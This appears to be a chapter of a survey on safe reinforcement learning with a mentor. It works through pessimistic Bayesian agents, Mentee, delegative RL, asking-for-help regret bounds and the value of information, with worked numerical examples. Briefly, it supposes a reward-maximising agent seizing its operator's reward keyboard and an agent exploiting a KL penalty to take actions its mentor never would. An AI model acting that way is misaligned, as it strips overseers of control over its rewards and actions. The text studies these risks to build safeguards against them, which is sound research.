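Records have an advantage over a mentor's recommendations because they include results. ATAC scored 102.5 using records whose behaviour policy averaged 14.9, while copying the same records scored only 11.8. An agent that always obeyed a mentor of that quality could not have found out that the advice was poor.

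## Asking a mentor when the agent reasons over possible worlds

An agent with a live mentor needs a rule for when to ask. Counting visits to each state and asking in unfamiliar ones fails if the agent never sees the same state twice, or if an action that was safe last year has since become dangerous. Some agents instead keep a list of ways the world might work, with a probability for each, and use it to decide how to act and when to ask.

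Each entry in the list is a *world-model*, which assigns a probability to every possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent begins with a *prior*, its initial probability for each model. After every step, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These updated probabilities are the *posterior*. If two models start with equal probabilities, and the first gave what happened a probability of 0.9 while the second gave it 0.3, the agent now considers the first three times as likely as the second.

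### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build a pessimistic agent on such a posterior. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by probability and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds β.
2. For each policy, calculate the expected future reward in every model it kept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest of these is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
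3. Find the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. Decide whether to ask the mentor. If it asks, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 3.

Suppose there are four models and two policies, a familiar route and a new one.

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar route | Value of new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
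| 3 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With β at 0.95, the agent keeps models 1 to 3. In the worst case, the new route is worth 0 and the familiar route 0.4, so the agent prefers the familiar route. With β at 0.85, it keeps only models 1 and 2 and prefers the new route, whose worst case is then 0.8. An agent that maximised expected reward would also take the new route, because its expected reward is 0.78, compared with 0.49 for the familiar route.

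The models the agent keeps play the same role as the confidence interval in the bandit examples. Cohen and Hutter adapted the rule from an optimistic agent that maximises the best case over a set of models. They replaced the best case with the worst, much as offline methods turn an exploration bonus into a penalty.

### When the agent asks

Without a mentor, this agent could get stuck like the pessimistic learner that keeps pulling arm A. While it stays on the familiar route, it gets no evidence against model 3, and a worst-case planner has little reason to look for any. If a mentor takes the new route and earns a good reward, that result rules out models 3 and 4, and the new route's worst case rises to 0.8.

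To decide whether to ask, the agent keeps a second posterior over *mentor-models*, which are policies that the mentor might be following. It updates this posterior only when the mentor acts. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when the result is higher than its own pessimistic value plus random noise, for example noise spread evenly between 0 and 2.

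In the example, the pessimistic value is 0.4. If the agent draws model 1 and a mentor who takes the new route, the mentor's value is 0.9, so the agent asks the mentor when the noise is below 0.5, which has a probability of 25%. If it draws the same model and a mentor who takes the familiar route, the probability of asking is 5%. This is Thompson sampling, except that drawing an attractive possibility can lead the agent only to ask the mentor, not to try the action itself.

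The agent also asks the mentor whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. In "Heaven or Hell", for example, there are two equally likely worlds, and each of the two actions leads to Hell in one of them. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps both worlds, so both actions have a worst-case value of 0 and it asks. A mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven then chooses it.

This condition could make the agent ask forever, since a model might always predict that all reward will stop at the next step. Cohen and Hutter prevent this by requiring that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. Each new reward then rules out any model that predicted zero.

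### As good as the mentor, with fewer and fewer questions

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's true policy is among its mentor-models. Both sets may be infinite, as long as one could number their members 1, 2, 3 and so on. The mentor need not be skilled. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's pessimistic policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's policy, and the probability of asking tends to zero.

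This is because any model that stays probable must eventually predict correctly what happens under the policies the agent keeps seeing. If the mentor's policy still looked better than the agent's, the agent would keep asking and learn what that policy is worth. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor would then rise until the agent had no reason to ask.

The theorem gives no rate at which the probability of asking tends to zero. If that probability were 1/√t at step t, it would tend to zero, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop entirely. The theorem also compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, even if the agent has already ruined its prospects.

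The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any event that a program could recognise from the history and the agent's next action, under the same kind of time and memory limits as the world-models. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes E unless an action chosen by the mentor has already caused it. This holds even if nobody has described E to the agent or thought of it.

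The proof uses a doomed copy of the true world model, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before then, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the doomed copy less likely relative to the truth. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far. For example, the chance that it ever drops to a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%. With β close enough to 1, the agent therefore always keeps the doomed copy among the models it considers, and any policy that would immediately cause E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent chooses another policy or, if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, asks the mentor.

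The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the doomed copy's prior probability divided by w. Suppose w is 1/2 and c is one in a million. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, β must be at least 0.999999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a while at the start. That doesn't raise c, however, because the mentor's experience fits the doomed copy just as well as the truth.

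It is unclear how useful an agent with such a high β would be. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would often outperform people, because people miss many patterns in their surroundings that are at least 99% likely to be real. But with β at 0.99 in the example, the bound on the chance of failure is 20,000, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of accident might also avoid producing a new cure.

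Less pessimism may be enough in some cases. In another informal example, an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one world-model the reward measures the operator's satisfaction, and in another it is whatever number someone types. A reward-maximising agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models gives seizing it no more value than the satisfaction model predicts, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled this.

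The theorem also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program within the limits could tell which actions those are. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that imitating the mentor gives weaker protection. A Bayesian imitator that has seen too little to rule out an action must give it some probability, even if the mentor would never take it. A reward-maximising agent with a KL penalty for departing from the imitator can exploit this. If the imitator gives the action a one-in-a-million chance, always taking it in that situation adds only ln 1,000,000, or about 14, to the divergence.

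### Leaving only exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, and in response they proposed an agent called *Mentee*, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. When the mentor is not exploring for it, Mentee maximises expected reward over its whole posterior, so in the table above it would take the new route and accept a 10% chance of getting nothing.

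Mentee asks when it expects to learn from the answer. For every number of steps m, it calculates its expected *information gain*, the average amount its beliefs would change if the mentor acted for the next m steps. It divides the gain by m, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result at 1. It then averages the capped value over the last m steps, so that the mentor tends to stay in control long enough to finish a demonstration. The probability of asking is the weighted sum of these averages over all m, with weights 1/(m(m + 1)) that add up to 1.

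Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of asking also tends to zero, and that its value eventually reaches at least the mentor's. The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, which means the agent has only a finite amount to learn, but it would gain infinite information if its probability of asking stayed above some fixed level.

They point out that only the exploration is safe, because Mentee can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own beliefs. In "Heaven or Hell", where the pessimistic agent always asks, Mentee may choose for itself. At the first step there are no earlier steps to average over, and the formula gives Mentee at most a π²/6 − 1 chance of asking, or about 64%. It therefore chooses for itself at least about 36% of the time and, averaged over the two versions of the problem, ends up in Hell at least about 18% of the time.

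Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used Thompson sampling. Mentee asked its mentor in 6.7% of steps. The three other agents had no mentor, so the test shows that a safe mentor helps, but not that information gain is a better reason to ask than any other.

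### A finite list of worlds and a regret bound

Neither of these agents has a guaranteed limit on how much reward it loses along the way. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains one under much stronger assumptions. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent knows the reward in every state, and that the truth is one of N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must also be *ε-sane*, which means that it never takes an action that damages long-run value and that, in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

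The algorithm is a variant of PSRL, the version of Thompson sampling for problems with many steps:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, draw a hypothesis from the posterior and adopt a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, check every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor might take this action under all of them, take it. Otherwise, let the mentor act.
3. Update the posterior on the new state and, after a query, on the mentor's choice.
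4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the current one goes, take only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and ask when there are none.

In "Heaven or Hell", neither action passes the check at first, so the agent asks the mentor. The mentor's choice rules out one hypothesis, after which the agent can act alone. Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking only actions that it has seen the mentor take in the same state. The check is less strict, because the agent may take an action it has not seen the mentor take if the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis.

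Each query is informative because the remaining hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do. This limits the expected number of queries to order ln N/(ηε). The threshold η works rather like 1 − β, since it lets the agent ignore very improbable dangers. It also carries a similar risk, which is that the agent discards the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1). With 100 hypotheses and ε at 0.1, an η of 0.001 gives a risk of up to 10% and a query limit of order 46,000. Lowering η to 0.0001 cuts the risk to 1% and raises the limit to order 460,000.

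Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy from the starting state, as a share of the highest possible reward, so regret includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. For an agent with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of queries is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 0.1 with 10 queries, and a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 0.01 with 100 queries.

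The regret bound also contains a factor of N^1.5, so its constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, four actions and ε at 0.1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 60 trillion steps, even if every other constant takes its most favourable value. Someone must also choose T and η in advance for a particular horizon.

This agent can do much better than its mentor. In a bandit, where no pull does lasting harm, a mentor who picks arms at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough. With two arms that average 0.9 and 0.5, always asking would earn 0.7 per pull on average, while Kosoy's agent approaches 0.9 as the horizon grows. Cohen and Hutter's theorem would guarantee only 0.7 here, but it would also hold for a mentor who never takes the best action.

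### Where the assumptions could fail

The true world has to be on the agent's list. If all four models in the table left out a cliff on the familiar route, no value of β would protect the agent. If the evidence contradicts all of Kosoy's hypotheses, the algorithm divides by zero and its next action is undefined. The safety theorem for the pessimistic agent also requires the list to contain the doomed copy of the true world for every event that anyone might want to prevent.

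Cohen and Hutter can meet this requirement by using an enormous class of models, such as every world that a program could simulate within generous limits, but the agent then has no practical way to calculate its posterior or its plans. Their approximate algorithm goes through every sequence of actions and results up to a set horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. If there are four actions and two possible results for each, there are more than 10^400 sequences. Plaut and colleagues show that, under other assumptions, an agent can have guarantees without a prior over worlds.

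The agent's protection also depends on the mentor acting safely. Once the mentor has caused an event, the doomed copy for that event predicts zero reward, and the next positive reward rules it out. The agent can then cause the event again, perhaps in circumstances where it does more harm. If the mentor is a driver who once runs a red light safely at night, the agent is no longer protected against running red lights in general. It is still protected against a narrower event, such as running one in heavy traffic, only if that event has never happened.

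A person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to find by chance, and might well approve it if an agent proposed it. Cohen and Hutter therefore have the mentor choose actions instead of vetting the agent's, so the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger. Where a mentor can reliably spot risky actions, Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better because it interferes less with the agent.

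### Attempts at workable versions

*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a simplified pessimistic agent by Jamie Bernardi, David Reber and colleagues. Instead of world-models, the agent stores a distribution over the possible value of each action in each state. It acts on a low quantile of that distribution, a number that the true value probably exceeds. In a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where a fall meant zero reward forever, the agent never fell, outperformed a safe mentor who moved at random, and eventually stopped asking for help. The proof of the safety theorem doesn't carry over, because an agent without world-models has no doomed copy to keep. The team's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the grid version as finished, a neural-network version as in progress and a faithful Bayesian version as on hold.

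In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes finding the worst plausible world by training an adversary. The adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model, where it can try dangerous ideas without doing harm. Allowing the adversary a looser fit makes the agent more pessimistic. The method resembles ATAC, whose critic is also an adversary that looks for the least favourable explanation of the data. Both methods share a weakness, which is that they protect the agent only from dangers the adversary finds.

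An adversary with too much freedom could find a way for any action to end badly, leaving the agent unable to act. Cohen suggests limiting the pessimism to particular questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and collecting data showing that ordinary actions are harmless. He also argues that an agent too pessimistic to be useful fails gracefully. The post reports no experiments.

A third approach uses Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function and give an uncertainty for each prediction. Cohen, in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, called pessimistic reinforcement learning "tricky" in practice and said that an attempt to make Gaussian processes faster while still estimating values well was not working. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) presents a version whose running time grows as n log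 n, where n is the number of data points. The standard method's running time grows as n³. For a million data points, n log₂ n is about 20 million, while n³ is 10^18. The new version clearly outperformed earlier fast methods on standard prediction tasks, but these tasks involve no agent or mentor.

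## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations: what can be guaranteed

An agent that reasons over possible worlds has a guarantee only if the true world is among those it considers. The agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) needs no prior over worlds. It asks for help when its situation is unlike those where the mentor has already shown it what to do, so it needs a way to measure how similar two situations are.

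### Getting through every round

In each round, the agent observes a state and either chooses an action or lets the mentor choose. The *payoff* of an action is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs over all rounds, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

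Small losses in each round reduce the product of the payoffs much more than their average. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through them all. For a 99% chance, it needs a payoff of about 0.99999 in each round.

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from what the mentor does. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely knows that no crash happened, but not how likely one was.

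Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. If these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the regret is about 0.01. Online learners usually aim for an *average* regret per round that approaches zero, but that isn't enough here. If total regret grows like √T over T rounds, the average over 10,000 rounds is only 0.01, but the total is 100, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−100) times the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the *total* regret to approach zero as T grows. Mistakes can only add up within a run, so this goal compares runs of different planned lengths, and an agent that will act for longer has to be more careful from the start.

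### Using advice from a similar state

The main assumption is *local generalisation*, which means that what the mentor did in a similar state is nearly as good here. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) for the payoff of action a in that state. For some number L, any two states s and s′ must satisfy

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Both payoffs are for the present state s, one from doing what the mentor would do in s and the other from doing what the mentor would do in s′. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. If a doctor can safely ignore a spot 3 mm wide, then a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably harmless too. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, applying the advice for the first spot to the second lowers the payoff by at most 0.002.

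Without an assumption of this kind, even a mentor with a very simple policy may not be enough. Suppose the states are random points between 0 and 1. The mentor takes action 1 inside one hidden interval of length 1/100,000 and action 0 everywhere else, and any other choice always causes catastrophe. Over a million rounds, about ten states will fall inside the interval, but an agent that makes 10,000 queries has at most a 10% chance of finding it. If the agent always takes action 0 where it hasn't asked, it will almost certainly be wrong when one of those ten states comes up. If it tries action 1 in a state where it hasn't asked, that state is almost certainly outside the interval.

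### When asking rarely is almost sure to fail

Local generalisation isn't sufficient either. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if an agent queries its mentor in a share of rounds that approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows, then in the worst case it becomes almost sure to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the states between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and a coin toss decides which one is safe. The risk is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges, so local generalisation holds. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

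Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, and L is 1. The agent never asks in at least 90% of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0000025, and together they leave the agent with about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a billion rounds, a million queries and 32 million sections, that chance is about 2%, although the agent makes a hundred times as many queries.

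The number of sections grows with T in this proof, so the mentor's policy becomes more and more complicated. An agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

### Follow a default learner, and ask when far from the evidence

"Simple enough" has the same meaning here as in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. There are two standard measures of how complicated a class of policies is:

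- The *VC dimension* is the largest number of states for which the class allows every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on a small spot and ignores a larger one.
- The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the states can force on the best possible learner. For those same rules it is infinite, because the opponent can keep picking sizes ever closer to the cut-off.

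Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and states that are not too concentrated in any small region. The agent starts with a *default learner*, an ordinary online algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. In each round, it does the following:

1. Get a proposed action from the default learner.
2. Among the recorded states where the mentor took that same action, find the one nearest to the present state.
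3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, or there is no such record, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and add it to the records.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random moments and uses those answers to train the default learner.

The agent acts without asking only if the mentor has taken the same action in a state within ε of the current one. Suppose ε is 0.5 mm and the records show that the mentor ignored a 2 mm spot and operated on a 6 mm one. If the default learner proposes ignoring a 2.2 mm spot, the agent ignores it. If the default learner proposes operating, the agent asks, because the mentor's closest recorded operation was on a spot 3.8 mm larger.

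The default learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the loss from each one. Whenever the agent acts alone, the mentor has already taken the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one, so by local generalisation the agent's payoff is at most Lε below the mentor's. Total regret, measured as the sum of these shortfalls, is therefore at most Lε times the expected number of mistakes.

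For example, suppose the mentor follows one of 32 known policies. An agent that saw the mentor's action every round could follow the majority of the policies not yet ruled out. Each mistake would rule out at least half of them, so the agent would make at most five. If the agent instead asks in about 32,000 randomly chosen rounds out of a million, it learns from only 3.2% of the rounds, and the bound rises to 5/0.032, or about 156 mistakes. If L is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, the loss from each mistake is at most 0.0001, so the total loss is at most 0.016. If a single number describes each state, the distance check adds on the order of 1/ε, or 1,000, queries.

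Researchers don't yet know whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an opponent can pick any state. Plaut and colleagues show that it is enough for some classes, using a different algorithm for states on a line. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor the first time a state falls in each one, and repeats that answer for later states in the same interval. After using an interval many times, the agent splits it in half and asks again where necessary.

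Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1, the mentor switches between two actions at a single unknown point, and L is 1. With a suitable interval length, the agent loses at most 0.004 in total over a million rounds and asks the mentor in at most 158,000 of them, or 16%. Over a billion rounds, it loses at most 0.00013 in total and asks in at most 2.8% of rounds. If the mentor could switch 100,000 times, as in the impossibility proof, the bound on the loss over a million rounds would be about 200, which guarantees nothing.

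### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A car that never moves is safe but useless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) therefore study whether the agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor when actions have lasting effects. Their paper, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, appeared in its final version in 2026 as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

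Regret is how much less reward the agent gets than a mentor who starts in the same state and acts alone for T steps. In "Heaven or Hell", the regret is nearly T if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell. The agent has no records at the first step, so it asks the mentor.

The proof has three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

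1. Start with any learner that does well when it sees the mentor's action in every round. Let it ask at random in k of the T rounds on average and learn only from those. The bound on its mistakes becomes T/k times what it would be for k rounds with an answer every time.
2. Add the distance check, which turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. Use the same agent, unchanged, in an environment with rewards. Its regret is at most T + 1 times its regret for avoiding catastrophe.

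The third reduction works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Avoiding catastrophe under a single definition wouldn't be enough, because equally safe policies can earn very different rewards.

Plaut and colleagues use this freedom to define catastrophe as failing to reach a chosen set of states. They split the agent's regret into two parts:

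- **Worse states.** For any set of states that the mentor tends to reach, the payoff can be the probability that the next state is in that set. If the agent's total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, then at any step its probability of being in that set is at most R below the mentor's. Each reward is at most 1, so this part costs at most R per step, or RT in total.
- **Worse actions in the same states.** The reward itself can also serve as the payoff, so this part costs at most R in total.

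The earlier bound of 0.016 means that the agent loses at most about that much reward per step on average. One wrong action can lose the agent a reward of 1 at every later step, so the *total* chance of such an action has to approach zero. The proof requires local generalisation for the probabilities of the next state as well. The same assumption about rewards is convenient but unnecessary, because the default learner makes few mistakes anyway.

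Both the regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than T, but only slightly more slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a state. For n numbers, both have order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, as the table does. The agent has to collect answers throughout an n-dimensional space, where halving the distance between records takes 2ⁿ times as many records.

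| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a query, T = 1 million | Steps needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The average regret per step falls at the same rate as the share of queries. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for an agent that measures distance between raw images. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the need to ask the mentor.

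They believe this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for general Markov decision processes, including those where mistakes can be permanent. Kosoy's earlier bound also covered permanent mistakes, but it depended on the discount factor and required finite numbers of states and hypotheses. The new guarantee allows infinitely many states, but the agent must still know a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

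### Who measures the distance, and who is the mentor?

The agent doesn't need to know L or how the states are encoded as numbers. It needs only the distance to the nearest relevant record, but that distance has to reflect danger. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone will treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same, even though their risks are very different. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. It would, but its designer would already have to know something about where the danger lies, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn from its mentor.

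Making different states look close is a more serious error than making similar states look far apart, because the first lets the agent act alone with no limit on the harm, while the second leads it to ask unnecessary questions. A cautious designer would therefore exaggerate distances and accept more questions. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exist, but Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether these methods measure distance as the theorem requires. Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied such detection widely for image classification but less for agents.

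The theorem allows the mentor to make mistakes, but they must form a consistent policy, such as always using an inferior drug for a certain type of patient. Suppose a doctor makes a fatal mistake on one patient but treats a nearly identical patient correctly. Copying the first decision for the second patient would be fatal, which violates local generalisation. The mentor must also give the same answer whenever the same state recurs, so a tired doctor whose decisions vary, or two doctors who disagree, would not satisfy the assumptions.

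The agent inherits the mentor's consistent errors, and even small ones accumulate over many rounds. A mentor with a payoff of 0.9999 in every round has only a 37% chance of getting safely through 10,000 rounds, and an agent with zero regret is no safer. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that perhaps nobody should use AI where no such mentor exists.

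A benchmark set by the mentor also limits what the agent can achieve. Its algorithm ignores the rewards it observes, so if the mentor prescribes an old drug, the agent cannot discover that a new one works better. Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic Bayesian agent can both outperform their mentors. Having several mentors partly remedies the problem. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves sublinear regret against the best of an agent's mentors, and its agent queries them less often over time.

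The first paper's algorithm also has a computational problem, because its default learner keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class. For a VC dimension of 5, one number per state and a million rounds, the proof allows this approximation to contain up to about 10²⁸ policies. Plaut and colleagues say the later algorithm is not ready for practical use either.

### Learning to abstain when there is no mentor

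A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can't ask for help but can always do nothing. In each round, it sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing brings a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited.

The existing policy works well on the most familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. If L is 1 and a new input is at a distance of 10, the worst possible loss is therefore less than 10. Inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next.

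The agent's rule depends on how far the input is from the familiar one:

- Beyond a distance of ln T, it always abstains. For a million rounds, this limit is about 14.
- Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and tracks the average reward from committing in each. It commits unless even the top of the confidence interval, with an allowance for variation inside the cube, is below zero. It then abstains in that cube for good.

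Inside the trusted region, the distance limits the loss, so the agent can be optimistic and try anything that might be worthwhile. Outside the region, the loss has no such limit, and the agent is completely pessimistic and never collects any evidence.

Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret has order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that an input is at least ln T away),

where n is the number of dimensions and constants are left out. This grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs. In one dimension, though, the first term alone exceeds T until there are about 25 million rounds.

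The second term is the loss from never trying unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the probability that an input is at least a distance r away is 1/r. The agent then abstains on about 7% of inputs over a million rounds and still on about 3.6% over a trillion, even if committing would have earned the full reward of 1 every time, which a mentor could have told the agent.

Two impossibility results show that some caution is necessary and that it sometimes isn't enough. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms do this, since they begin by trying every arm once. If instead every input is at distance T, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, because committing might earn 1 each time or lose nearly LT at the first attempt, and the agent can't find out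 which without committing.

The agent also needs to know L and the amount of noise, and doing nothing must always be safe. That may not be true for a surgical robot halfway through an operation. The losses in this model are also irreparable only relative to the length of the run. A loss of a million ruins a run of a million rounds, but the agent could make up for it over a trillion rounds. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying states that the agent can never leave, where later success could not make up for the loss.

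## When to explore, play safe or ask: the value of information and the price of a query

Liaw and Plaut's agent can only abstain or commit, because it has nobody to ask. An agent with a mentor can also ask. To choose between avoiding an uncertain action, trying it and asking about it, the agent needs to know how much the mentor's answer is worth.

The *value of information* is the expected value of the best choice after learning something, minus the expected value of the best choice now. In the earlier example, arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, while arm C has a fixed but unknown reward, which is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise. With one round to play, the best choice now is A. Learning C's reward first would let the learner pull the better arm and average 0.66, so the information is worth 0.06 in that round.

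### Comparing the three options

Suppose a mentor knows what C pays and charges a price *c* to reveal it. Over T rounds, the learner can expect a total of

- 0.6T if it plays safe and always pulls A
- 0.66T − 0.16 if it explores, by trying C once and then keeping the better arm
- 0.66T − c if it asks first.

Exploring and asking provide the same information. Exploring loses an average of 0.16 in reward, because C is bad 80% of the time and the first pull then earns 0.2 less than A would have. Over ten rounds, playing safe earns 6, exploring earns 6.44 on average, and asking earns 6.6 − c on average, where c is the price of the query. Asking is therefore best if c is below 0.16, and exploring is best if c is higher. However many rounds there are, the answer is never worth more than 0.16, because the learner can get the same information by exploring and lose only that much on average.

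This limit disappears when a mistake is permanent. Suppose a bad C gives a reward of 0.4 once and the learner can earn nothing afterwards. Exploring then yields 0.18T + 0.32 on average, which is less than the 0.6T from playing safe for any number of rounds. Over ten rounds, exploring yields 2.12 and playing safe yields 6. Asking still yields 6.6 − c, so it is better than playing safe if c is below 0.6. Over 100 rounds, this threshold rises to 6.

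The value of the answer also depends on how reliable the mentor is. The table gives the highest price worth paying for an answer from a mentor who is always right and from one who is right 90% of the time whichever type C is.

| Mentor | If C is bad, trying it | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | costs 0.2 once | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always right | also ends all later reward | 0.06 | 0.60 | 6.00 |
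| Right 90% of the time | costs 0.2 once | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time | also ends all later reward | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

With ten rounds and permanent mistakes, a 10% error rate in the mentor's advice reduces the value of asking from 0.60 to 0.09. The mentor correctly recommends C with probability 0.18, which gains 3, and wrongly recommends it with probability 0.08, which loses 5.6. If the mentor were right less than about 88% of the time, the advice would be worth nothing, because the learner would do better to ignore a recommendation of C.

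The zero in the table has a different cause. When mistakes do little harm and 100 rounds remain, the learner should test C even if the mentor calls it bad, because C still has a 2.7% chance of being good. The mentor's answer has no value here because it can't change the learner's choice.

### Good's theorem

If the mentor charges nothing, asking can't lower the expected total in this example. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true in general. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the proof with a grid, which looks like this for one round of the example:

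| | C is good (probability 0.2) | C is bad (probability 0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Pull C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Best in column | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

A learner that doesn't ask has to pick one row and gets that row's average, while one that asks can pick the best entry in whichever column turns out to be true. No row has an entry higher than the best one in its column, so the average of the best entries is at least as high as any row's average. The same argument works for any number of actions and possible findings. Asking is strictly better if some possible finding would change the learner's choice.

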